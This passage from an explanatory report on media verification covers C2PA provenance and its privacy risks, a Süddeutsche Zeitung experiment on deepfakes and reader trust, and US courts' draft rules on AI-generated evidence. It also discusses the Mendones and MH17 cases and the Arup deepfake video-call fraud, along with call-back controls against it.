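A manifest can include the time, place and camera details. Schellmann and colleagues warn that publishing all of this could reveal where an anonymous source or a reporter was, and could break privacy law in some countries. An authoritarian government could also use the records to track journalists. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) introduces a report that sets out seven scenarios of this kind, which about 30 experts reviewed, but the scenarios don't measure how often such abuse happens.

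Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes two warnings from the WITNESS report. Signed records can build up into a detailed profile of one person's work. Checking a record can also leave a trace of who checked it, because the software may have to contact a server to fetch the record or confirm a certificate, and whoever runs the server can log the request.

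The coalition replies that a record needn't identify anyone. Version 2.0 of the standard removed personal identity from the core specification, and a publisher can remove sensitive assertions before releasing a picture. That protects people after publication but does little for a photographer stopped at a checkpoint with the original files on her memory card. Some organisations therefore send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't support C2PA. Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that the most dangerous reporting then looks the least verified.

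### Genuine footage without a record

Many freelancers and most bystanders don't have signing cameras. WITNESS expects that a significant share of online material will never have traceable provenance. Whether a missing record should make an editor suspicious depends on how common records are.

Suppose that 5% of genuine bystander videos have a valid record and no fakes do. A missing record is then 95% likely if a video is genuine and certain if it is fake. That likelihood ratio of 0.95 should hardly change an editor's mind. If 80% of genuine videos had records, the ratio would fall to 0.2, and a video that started with even odds would have only about a 17% chance of being genuine. Unsigned footage will therefore look less credible as more people adopt the standard.

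That calculation would be unfair to a photographer whose editor told her not to carry a signing camera. Almost all genuine pictures from people in her position lack a record, so the ratio for those pictures stays close to 1. An editor can allow for this by asking why the record is missing. Readers who see a marked picture beside an unmarked one usually can't allow for it unless the newsroom tells them that it sometimes omits records to protect people.

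### Stolen keys and changing support

Anyone who extracts a camera's private key can sign forgeries with it, and a faulty camera can sign forgeries itself. In September 2025, a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture from another source. Nikon rightly suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but this also removed the backing for every genuine picture signed with them. A trusted timestamp can show that somebody signed a picture before a key was stolen, but it doesn't help if the camera was faulty from the start.

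Records can also fail because the standard changes. At the Toronto meeting, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, pointed out that recent checking software does not accept records made under early versions. An archive could then contain unaltered photographs that fail the check. A newsroom can guard against this by storing the original file with a dated note of the result of its first check.

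Schellmann and colleagues point out that some companies on the coalition's steering committee also run platforms that delete metadata, and that any of them could lose interest in the standard. "Big tech is not going to help us," Angela Pacienza, executive editor of The Globe and Mail, told the Toronto meeting. News organisations have taken over one part of the system. *Media Provenance*, from IPTC, describes a list of publishers whose identity IPTC has confirmed, so that software can recognise their signatures. Being on the list doesn't guarantee that a publisher is accurate, and publishers still depend on other companies for cameras and editing software.

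### Vouching for a picture under the newsroom's own name

One long-established news organisation told the Princeton workshop that it had declined to take part in C2PA. It argued that its name already gave readers a reason to believe it, and that adding someone else's badge might weaken that reason. A newsroom could instead check records internally and publish the picture on its own authority, as the organisation in the Princeton report has to do for now.

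For a well-known newsroom, keeping signed provenance records internal is probably better at present than publishing them. Its editors still get most of the benefit, because they can see how a photographer edited a picture and ask about it before publication. No platform can delete the records, and the newsroom doesn't have to publish anyone's location. But readers have to trust the newsroom, and CBS's assurances about the Killian memos show that such trust can be misplaced. The newsroom can reduce that problem by stating beside a disputed picture what it checked, and by letting an outside examiner see the full record if someone challenges it.

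A local paper that runs pictures from abroad has more reason to show the provenance record, since readers may doubt that it could have checked the pictures itself. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) found in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* that provenance labels made images seem more credible, though an image that seems credible may still have a wrong caption.

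Records may be most useful between news organisations, where both sides have trained staff and can agree to keep the manifest intact. A newspaper that bought Hajj's picture of Beirut in 2006 had only Reuters' assurance that it was sound. With a complete record, the paper's picture desk could have seen that somebody had used the clone tool on the smoke, and called the agency before printing the picture.

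## Whether audiences trust verified news more: the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

A newsroom that checks pictures internally and publishes them under its own name depends on readers knowing how reliable it is. Epistemic trust, meaning reliance on a source for knowledge, is well placed when the source is reliable. If readers can't tell a careful newsroom from a careless one, they may believe both or neither, and careful checking will then do little to improve what the public knows.

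Convincing fakes could make people doubt all news or send them back to the outlets they consider careful. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested which happens at the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, suspected that trustworthiness would become more valuable. He says in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* that if something "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

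### A quiz that most readers failed

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ emailed subscribers an invitation to take a short quiz and showed a pop-up invitation to 1% of visitors to its website. In all, 17,199 people took it, and 16,195 of them were subscribers. About half were 60 or older.

The researchers randomly gave roughly half of these readers a quiz that showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated, and asked which was generated. Readers could also answer "both" or "none". The control group saw the same real pictures, each beside the original photo that the researchers had altered to make the fake, and had to name the country where each photo was taken. Both groups looked at similar pictures for about four minutes, but only the first had to tell real from generated.

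Readers who took the AI quiz answered correctly 28% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers. More than a third got all three pairs wrong, and about 2% got all three right. In the control group, 88% of answers were correct.

The researchers could also match the answers of about 6,000 participants to SZ's records of visits and subscriptions. This is the study's main strength, because people often misreport how much news they read.

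### Less trust but more visits

The table gives the main effects of the AI quiz compared with the control quiz. The intervals follow from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the AI quiz | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation, 0 to 6 | 5.6 | +0.22 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Trust in SZ, 0 to 3 | 2.9 | −0.019 | −0.029 to −0.009 |
| Daily visits to SZ, first three days | 4.7 | +0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
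| Daily visits to SZ, days 16 to 20 | 4.6 | +0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Still subscribed after five months | 96.5% | +1.2 points | 0.3 to 2.1 points |

The clearest effect was a rise in concern, even though most readers were already close to the top of the scale. Trust fell slightly for every source in the survey, including the public broadcasters, the tabloid Bild and three social media platforms. For SZ itself, the drop was equivalent to about one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point.

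Trust in each outlet fell by around 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readers' answers vary. The figure in the 2025 version of the paper by Campante and colleagues is 0.1. The two figures probably measure different things, since the combined index for all the sources fell by about 0.09.

Yet the same readers made about 2.5% more visits to SZ in the first three days, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 5%. By the third week, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

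The effect on subscriptions appeared later. After five months, the cancellation rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the treatment group, a reduction of about a third. With about 3,000 readers in each group, that is about 36 fewer cancellations, with a confidence interval of 8 to 65. Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year to the paper, but this large sum is inferred from a few dozen readers.

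Oddly, the four-minute quiz still affected cancellations months after its effect on visits had faded. Perhaps some readers decided whether to cancel only when their subscription came up for renewal. The quiz made no measurable difference to what readers said they would pay, so the only evidence that they valued the paper more is their behaviour.

### How a newspaper can gain when fakes improve

Campante and colleagues explain the result by treating each outlet's reports as noisy signals of the truth. Readers want accuracy, so demand for an outlet falls as the variance of its signal, a measure of how far its reports stray from the truth, rises. Generative AI adds an amount Δ to this variance. An outlet that checks its material well lets in only a fraction of it, α, which is between 0 and 1:

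careful outlet: new variance = old variance + α × Δ

careless outlet: new variance = old variance + Δ

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 2 and a social media feed with 4, and better fakes add 4. Suppose readers compare the two by the ratio of their variances.

| Situation | Newspaper | Feed | Feed's variance divided by newspaper's |
|---|---|---|---|
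| Before better fakes | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| After, if the newspaper lets in a quarter (α = 0.25) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| After, if it lets in three-quarters (α = 0.75) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

The newspaper becomes less reliable in both cases, so readers are right to trust it less. In the first case, the feed gets worse faster, so readers have more reason to choose the newspaper. In the second, the newspaper still checks more than the feed does but loses some of its advantage. By this comparison, the newspaper gains only if it keeps out more than half of the added error.

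An extended version of the model lets outlets pay to lower α. Better outlets then invest more in checking and can charge higher prices. The prediction is encouraging for newsrooms worried about the cost of verification, but it depends on readers knowing which outlets have a low α. A newspaper with a good reputation and poor checks would gain just as much, at least until somebody exposed it.

The SZ experiment could not test that assumption. The quiz didn't mention how SZ checks its pictures, so readers who came back were acting on an opinion of the newspaper they already held.

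### Readers who already trusted the paper

That opinion was unusually high. In the control group, average trust in SZ was 2.91 out of 3, compared with 0.26 for TikTok. Participants had chosen to take a quiz from a newspaper that most of them paid for, and beSpacific describes SZ as centre-left. The experiment therefore shows that a trusted newspaper can keep its readers when they learn how good fakes have become. It offers little guidance on how an outlet that people distrust or have never heard of could win them over.

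The results for light readers are the closest evidence on that question, and they are inconclusive. These readers visited SZ about once every three days, and the estimated effect of the AI quiz on their visits was almost zero. But the interval around that estimate extends about 20% of their average in either direction. Heavy readers increased their visits by a little over 2%, and the interval is too wide to rule out the same percentage increase among light readers.

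The study also doesn't establish how long such a warning works. In February 2026, a follow-up survey of 1,683 people from a different sample found no measurable effect on concern or trust. The original effect may not last, or people may have become so used to AI images by then that the quiz no longer surprised them.

A second trial at SZ is larger and closer to what a newsroom might do. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), it covered about 150,000 subscribers in September and October 2025. One group got an article with a quiz on how to recognise deepfake videos, another got a different SZ article, and a third got no email. The registration lists no results. The trial's main outcomes are again visits and subscriptions, so it will not show whether readers became better at judging what to believe.

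### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose a reader believes 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and after a warning about AI, she believes 70% and 30%. She has become more suspicious but hardly any better at telling true stories from false ones. She would have become better at it if she still believed 80% of the true stories but only 20% of the false ones.

Extra suspicion can make people wrong more often. If 90 of every 100 stories a reader sees are true, she judges 78 correctly before the warning and 70 after it, because she catches one more false story but rejects nine more true ones.

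In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers then classified more online news as false, but they were no better at distinguishing true stories from false ones. A newsroom that regularly publishes alarming articles about deepfakes may have the same effect on its audience.

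High trust, by contrast, can lead people to believe fake articles. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) asked people to rate articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). South Africans gave an average rating of 3.45, and people from other countries gave 3.04. The South Africans made smaller errors on true articles and larger ones on fakes. People who read more news about South Africa showed a similar tendency, so familiarity with the subject did not help them spot fakes.

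By this standard, the SZ quiz did not improve its readers' judgment much, because it lowered trust in SZ and in social media by similar amounts relative to the spread of answers. But these readers already trusted SZ far more than TikTok, and by visiting SZ more often they were probably relying more on a source that deserved it. A change in surveyed trust can't show whether such reliance is deserved, which depends on how reliable the source is.

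### Labels, credits and explanations

Readers may not notice the labels that newsrooms hope will help them recognise careful work. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

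This can be consistent with the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, in which provenance labels made images seem more credible. A label may persuade only the people who look at it. If so, newsrooms would do better to put the important facts in the caption or the first paragraph than to rely on a small symbol in the corner.

Telling readers that AI helped produce a story can lower their trust in a newsroom. In an American survey experiment, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found that people trusted articles labelled as AI-generated less, although they did not rate them as less accurate or fair. A newsroom that discloses its use of AI may therefore look worse than one that uses it without saying so. The loss of trust largely disappeared when the articles also listed their sources, which suggests that disclosure works better when it also tells readers what the story was based on.

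Experiments on showing readers how journalists work have had mixed results. When Gina Masullo and colleagues in Texas added a box explaining how and why journalists had reported a story, readers rated the news organisation more favourably. In an earlier Swedish experiment, Michael Karlsson and colleagues found that several transparency features had almost no effect on credibility.

Even a favourable rating would not show that readers' trust was better placed, because a careless newsroom can write a reassuring box too. CBS could truthfully have told viewers in 2004 that it had consulted four document examiners. A box helps readers judge the work only if it includes something they can check or that would embarrass the newsroom if it were false, such as the satellite image that the BBC matched to the road in Cameroon. Researchers could test this by showing readers a well-checked story and a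 badly checked one, each with an honest account of the reporting, and seeing whether readers believe the first more often.

### Politicians who call true stories fake

A politician gains from the liar's dividend only if audiences accept the false denial. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether they do in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then saw a response from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation.

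The researchers tested two versions of this defence. One stressed how hard it is to know what is true when so much is fake. The other tried to rally the politician's supporters by accusing opponents of a smear. When people had read about the scandal in text, both versions raised support among both the politician's supporters and opponents. Both also worked better than apologising or staying silent.

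In two of the experiments, some participants (3,467 in all) watched video of the scandal, and for them the same claims were largely ineffective. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive, because there were some signs that blaming opponents still helped. They also point out that the usual explanation for the difference assumes people readily believe what they see. The experiments were complete by 2024, before the video generators used to make many of the fakes of 2025 and 2026 came out, so the result for video may no longer hold.

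Encouragingly, false claims of fakery did not reduce participants' general trust in the media in these experiments, and in one of them a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain from making such a claim. Verification clearly helped the audience here, because it restored the effect of a true story that the politician had tried to discredit. A fact-check can only do this for people who see it and are willing to believe its publisher.

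### What Americans say about news organisations

Some newsrooms, including the organisation that declined to join C2PA, argue that their reputation is enough. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show how far newsrooms in the United States could rely on reputation. Figures in brackets are from September 2025 or from Gallup's 2025 survey.

| Survey and question | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
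| Gallup, September 2026: a great deal or fair amount of trust in mass media | 33% (28%) | 22% (8%) | 50% (51%) |
| Pew, September 2026: at least some trust in information from national news organisations | 62% (56%) | 50% (44%) | 73% (69%) |
| Pew, September 2026: the same for local news organisations | 75% (70%) | 69% (64%) | 81% (78%) |
| Pew, September 2026: the same for social media sites | 38% (37%) | 37% (37%) | 40% (37%) |
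| Pew, December 2025: confidence in journalists | 43% | 25% | 61% |

Gallup's figures show a rise in trust in the media (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*), and Republicans account for most of it (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*). Pew Research Center found increases in both parties (2026, *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*).

The two surveys overlapped in September 2026, but one found that a third of Americans trust the news and the other found that nearly two-thirds do. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. "Mass media" may remind people of everything they dislike on television, and "some trust" is easier to grant than "a fair amount". When Pew Research Center asked about journalists in December 2025, the result fell between the two.

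The rise is also less impressive over a longer period. In the Pew surveys, trust in national news organisations was 76% in 2016. It fell from 67% to 56% between March and September 2025, and by September 2026 it had recovered only about half of that loss.

Questions about particular outlets give a different result. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Among Republicans, the average across outlets fell from −1 to −6. People can apparently feel better about the media in general and worse about most of the outlets on a list, so newsrooms should be wary of headlines about trust that are based on one question.

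Trust also varies by age, which averages by party don't show. Among people aged 65 and over, 70% have at least some trust in national news organisations and 25% in social media. Among those under 30, the figures are 60% and 52%. The SZ result depends on readers sharply distinguishing an organisation with editors from a site where anyone can post, and many young adults seem not to.

### Distrust that checking does not address

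Much distrust may have nothing to do with whether reporters get their facts right. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much …*, reports that 55% of Americans think news outlets have too much political power. Someone with that view may accept that a newspaper's photograph is real but still object to which photographs and stories it chooses to run, and better geolocation would not change that person's mind.

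The speed of the changes supports this argument. According to Gallup, Republicans' trust in the mass media rose from 8% to 22% in a year, and no newsroom could have improved its checking enough in that time to explain it. Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points in YouGov's 2026 survey. CBS had changed owners in August 2025, which may have mattered more to Democrats than anything its standards staff did.

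The argument is convincing about overall trust in the media, so newsrooms shouldn't expect better verification to raise their trust ratings much. It is less convincing about belief in a particular report. People who distrust the media can still change their minds about one politician after a fact-check, and a sceptical viewer of the Minneapolis footage could see the phone in Alex Pretti's hand without trusting the newsroom that synchronised the footage. Bellingcat relied on this when it posted its findings as it made them.

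Reputation matters more locally, where the gap in trust between the parties is about half as wide as it is for national news organisations. Few local papers can analyse a disputed video themselves, but if a national newsroom shares its evidence, a local editor whom readers already trust can recheck it and explain it to them.

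## Carrying the practice into courts and companies

Judges and employees can use much of what newsrooms have learned about verification, but they work with different powers and deadlines. Readers can ignore a report they doubt, whereas a judge has to rule on a disputed recording, and an employee has to decide whether to pay when somebody who looks like the boss asks for money.

### The low bar in Rule 901

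In US federal courts, a party that wants to use a recording must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what the party claims. If a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, the judge normally admits it and lets the jury decide whether it is. A judge who thought there was only a 30% chance that it was genuine might still have to let the jury hear it.

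A party can usually meet this standard with one knowledgeable witness, such as a friend who recognises the voice. Schellmann and colleagues compare the rule to authentication in a newsroom, since neither establishes that the contents are true. But an editor has to settle both authenticity and truth before publishing, while a judge can leave them to the jury because the other side's lawyers can challenge the evidence first.

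### A draft rule for suspected deepfakes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a stricter procedure, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that an item was fabricated with generative AI would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. A judge who put the chance that it was authentic at 30% would then exclude the item.

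According to the draft's explanatory note, a knowledgeable witness will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake could fool the witness too. This reasoning is right for a friend who recognises a voice, but less convincing for the person who filmed the video and still has the phone, whom a newsroom would consider the best source available.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed listing eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge. They include odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. Anyone who had investigated the Killian memos at CBS would recognize the rest.

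Requiring evidence before an inquiry is meant to limit the liar's dividend. American defence lawyers have begun to use what the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* calls "the deepfake defense". Judges can already resist it. The committee cites a 2019 appeal in which the court approved excluding a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) describes an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was manipulated.

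The draft's threshold could be unfair to a challenger who has only a copy of a file that the opponent made. An editor can ask for the original without giving a reason but can't force anyone to provide it. AFP asked Kensington Palace for the original of its Mother's Day photograph and got no reply. A judge can order a party to hand over a file and penalise a refusal. The draft would work much better if challengers could get the original before they had to prove anything, though people without lawyers may not know to ask for it.

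### Why neither AI rule is in force

In May 2026, the committee decided not to amend Rule 901 for now, but to keep a draft ready. It had found few examples of courts dealing with suspected deepfakes. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey that January, 15 (1.6%) said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge who responded described a federal case in Texas in which a person was indicted based on fabricated audiovisual material that an informant had given the government. Prosecutors later dropped the case and gave no reason on the docket. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it.

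The committee returned to the question in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rulemaking project. Ontario plans to move faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November.

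The American committee has also held back Rule 707, which covers evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. A technician might present a facial recognition match without knowing how the software works. An expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. The draft would hold the software to the same standard and would ordinarily require an expert to explain it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

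A deepfake detector's score would probably come under Rule 707 if a party offered it without an expert. Under the draft note, the judge would consider whether anyone had validated the tool in conditions similar to those in the case. Newsrooms seldom know this when they run a compressed clip through a detector.

Experts disagree about whether courts need any new rules. In a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued that courts already have sufficient tools. Three scholars at Florida State University are more worried. In their paper's abstract, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they argue that the present system depends on the unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough, or at least notice when they can't.

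Detection experiments support the Florida scholars' view of people who have only the recording to judge by. Volunteers in the DF26 study caught barely half of the fakes. Pfefferkorn's position is stronger where lawyers obtain the original file, question whoever made it and look for contradictory records. Many litigants can't afford that, and two people without lawyers submitted the best-known courtroom deepfakes so far.

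### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

The case was a housing dispute in the Superior Court in Alameda County, California, where state rules of evidence apply. In March 2025, the plaintiffs asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her order, which lists nine exhibits she suspected had been altered or created with generative AI.

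Exhibits 6A and 6C were videos that supposedly showed a witness called Geri Haas. The speaker's face hardly moved, and the video looped. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that Kolakowski also found the delivery monotone and "generally robotic". She could compare these videos with exhibit 36, which also purported to show Haas and appeared to record a real conversation.

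At a hearing on 12 June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she couldn't reach them. This reinforced the judge's suspicion, according to EDRM, a trade group for lawyers who handle electronic evidence. The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she shouldn't end the case. On 9 September she imposed a terminating sanction, dismissing the lawsuit and barring the plaintiffs from filing it again. She refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

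A better video generator would have removed the stiff face and the loop, but it would not have produced a living witness for the other side to question. A missing witness doesn't prove that a recording is fake, since people sometimes die before trial, but the court then has to judge the recording without that witness's testimony.

The penalty was far heavier than anything a newsroom can impose on a stranger. Kolakowski dismissed the whole claim, including any part that might have been justified. The plaintiffs had asked her to decide the case on written and recorded evidence, so fabricating that evidence corrupted her only basis for a decision. If she had excluded the videos and let the lawsuit continue, litigants would have risked almost nothing by trying a deepfake.

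### The MH17 judgment

Dutch judges had to assess much more of the material open-source investigators use. On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. People had posted pictures and videos of a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile launcher, travelling through territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Bellingcat, which Higgins had launched that week, used these posts to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade.

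On 17 November 2022, the District Court of The Hague convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment. It found that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, had destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17.

Both main kinds of evidence about the launcher's journey were open to challenge. Ukraine's security service had intercepted the separatists' telephone calls, and Ukraine had a stake in the verdict. In 2018, Russia's defence ministry claimed that videos of the launcher were fakes. Lawyers for a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov, also disputed the reliability of the calls and images.

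The court considered whether the pieces of evidence fitted together, and did not discard evidence merely because somebody could have manipulated it. In the calls, separatists discussed receiving and moving a Buk. Phone mast records showed roughly where the speakers were, and the pictures showed a launcher along the same route at matching times. Someone who faked one video would have had to make it agree with the calls, the mast records and the other pictures.

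These records were not entirely independent of one another, because the mast data came from Ukrainian phone networks. The pictures were harder for any one party to control, because different people took them in different towns. The judges also had physical evidence of a kind nobody produced after the Al-Ahli explosion, including missile fragments with a distinctive bow-tie shape, one of which came from the body of a crew member.

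The judges were as careful about individual responsibility as Human Rights Watch was over Al-Ahli. They acquitted Pulatov because they found too little evidence that he had contributed to the use of the missile, and they did not establish who had fired it. Even strong evidence of a launcher's location can't show what each man in a chain of command did.

The verdict came more than eight years after the crash, which is longer than a newsroom can wait. The trial also had one weakness as a test of the evidence, because only Pulatov sent lawyers. They had every reason to attack the account of the launcher, but nobody represented the three men the court convicted.

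### What the Berkeley Protocol adds

Eight years is long enough for most of the original posts to disappear. Platforms delete violent videos, and users close their accounts. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations sets out how to collect such material so that a court can still use it. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office first published the protocol in 2020. It isn't binding on any court.

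An investigator who finds a relevant video saves the file, the web address, the page around it and the page's source code. A log records who collected them, when and how. The investigator then calculates the file's hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that a C2PA record contains, and stores an untouched copy. Anyone who needs to enhance, slow down or annotate the video works on a second copy. If the stored file's hash still matches years later, nobody has changed the file since the investigator saved it.

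The hash can't show what happened to a file before it was hashed. If the BBC had preserved the Evin clip this way, it would have had a fully documented fake. Preservation protects the evidence while someone else verifies it, and gives the next investigator the same file to work on. Having the same file would have helped with the Al-Ahli videos, where published timings of the same clip differed by several seconds.

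The log also prepares an investigator to testify. According to the Reuters Institute article, courts typically rely on human investigators to explain how they collected and checked open-source material. Lawyers can then ask what the investigator searched for, rejected and failed to find. Readers of the BBC's Cameroon thread could repeat the geolocation, but they couldn't question the team about matches it had abandoned. Such questions are harder to answer when the investigator used a chatbot, because it may give a different reply the next time. But an investigator who used one to suggest a place can still testify about checking that suggestion against the map.

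Newsrooms could easily adopt the hashes and logs. Testifying is more awkward, since it can expose confidential sources and make reporters look like agents of the prosecution. In 2002, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set aside an order for Jonathan Randal, formerly of The Washington Post, to testify about an interview. Its appeals chamber ruled that a court could compel war correspondents to testify only if their evidence was directly important and not reasonably available elsewhere. A newsroom that expects its work to reach a court can reduce the conflict by sending public posts to a separate archive as it finds them. The archivist can then testify about those files without drawing on the reporter's notes.

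### The video call at Arup

Companies have less time than courts and usually no opposing party to object. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message purportedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected fraud.

A video call removed the suspicion. The people on the screen looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, but Hong Kong police later said that everyone except the employee was fake. The police believed the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public recordings. The fake colleagues asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and abruptly ended the meeting. The fraudsters then sent more instructions in messages. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five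 bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

The employee had tried to verify the message, but the fraudsters supplied both the message and the call, so the familiar faces on the call added no independent evidence. A hoaxer does the same by supplying a clip along with the eyewitness and the clinic's web page that seem to confirm it.

A call-back would have broken that link. In a call-back, the employee hangs up and dials the finance chief's number from the company directory. A number in the message can't be trusted because the sender may control it, which is also why a reporter should reach a hospital through its switchboard. The later check with head office was in effect a call-back, and it exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone.

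Requiring a second person to approve large payments is like having an editor who took no part in the reporting. The second approval helps only if that person checks the request separately. Suppose a convincing fake gets past one approver 20% of the time. If two approvers each contact the finance chief through separate channels, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the fake 4% of the time. If the second approver only asks the first whether the request is genuine, both will miss it close to 20% of the time. CBS had several layers of approval in 2004, but most of them relied on Mapes.

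### Do call-backs work?

The public evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone imitating the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Companies are happy to tell stories like this one but have good reason to keep quiet when a check fails, so the stories don't show how often such checks work.

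The FBI has long advised companies to confirm payment requests through a separate channel, but losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier, remain large. Victims reported about US$2.8 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2024. The total doesn't show whether they had called back to confirm the request and been fooled anyway, or had never called.

There is better evidence that teaching people to spot fraud achieves little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated fraudulent emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The study tested emails rather than video calls, but the result is a reason to prefer a rule that applies to every large payment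 over one that depends on an employee becoming suspicious.

A call-back rule is cheap. If each call-back costs US$20 in staff time, the rule pays for itself by preventing one fraud of Arup's size in every 1.25 million calls. A company could also test its controls by sending staff fake payment requests with a realistic voice or video and counting how many reach final approval.

### Different costs, deadlines and opponents

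| | Newsroom | Court | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of an error | Readers, people in the story and the newsroom | The parties, one of whom may go to prison | Mostly the company |
| Time to decide | Minutes to months | Months to years | Minutes to days |
| Can the other side challenge it? | Partly before publication, freely afterwards | Yes, before the decision and on appeal | Only if staff contact the person supposedly asking |
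| Are mistakes published? | Often, as corrections | Often, in appeal rulings, though dropped cases may go unexplained | Rarely |

Newsrooms leave out what they can't confirm, and this practice works very well for companies. If an employee holds a payment because they can't confirm that the finance chief requested it, the delay usually costs little, and the real finance chief can always call back. The practice works less well in court, because a judge who excludes a recording still has to decide the case. Excluding a genuine video from a bystander could help convict an innocent person who has no other evidence.

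Companies could learn most from the last row. CBS published its panel's report on the memos, so other broadcasters could see where the checks had failed. Arup confirmed that it was the victim and said its systems had not been compromised, but it has said little about which approvals the 15 transfers went through. Other finance departments therefore know how the fraud began but not which control would have stopped it. Banks or insurers could collect companies' reports of how their controls failed and publish them without naming the companies.

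### When the source on the call may be fake

Reporters face Arup's problem whenever they interview a stranger by video, and Schellmann and colleagues ask how reporters can be confident of that person's identity. Public figures are targets too. In September 2024, Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. After the caller pressed him for opinions on sensitive subjects, including missile strikes on Russian territory, Cardin ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller wasn't Kuleba.

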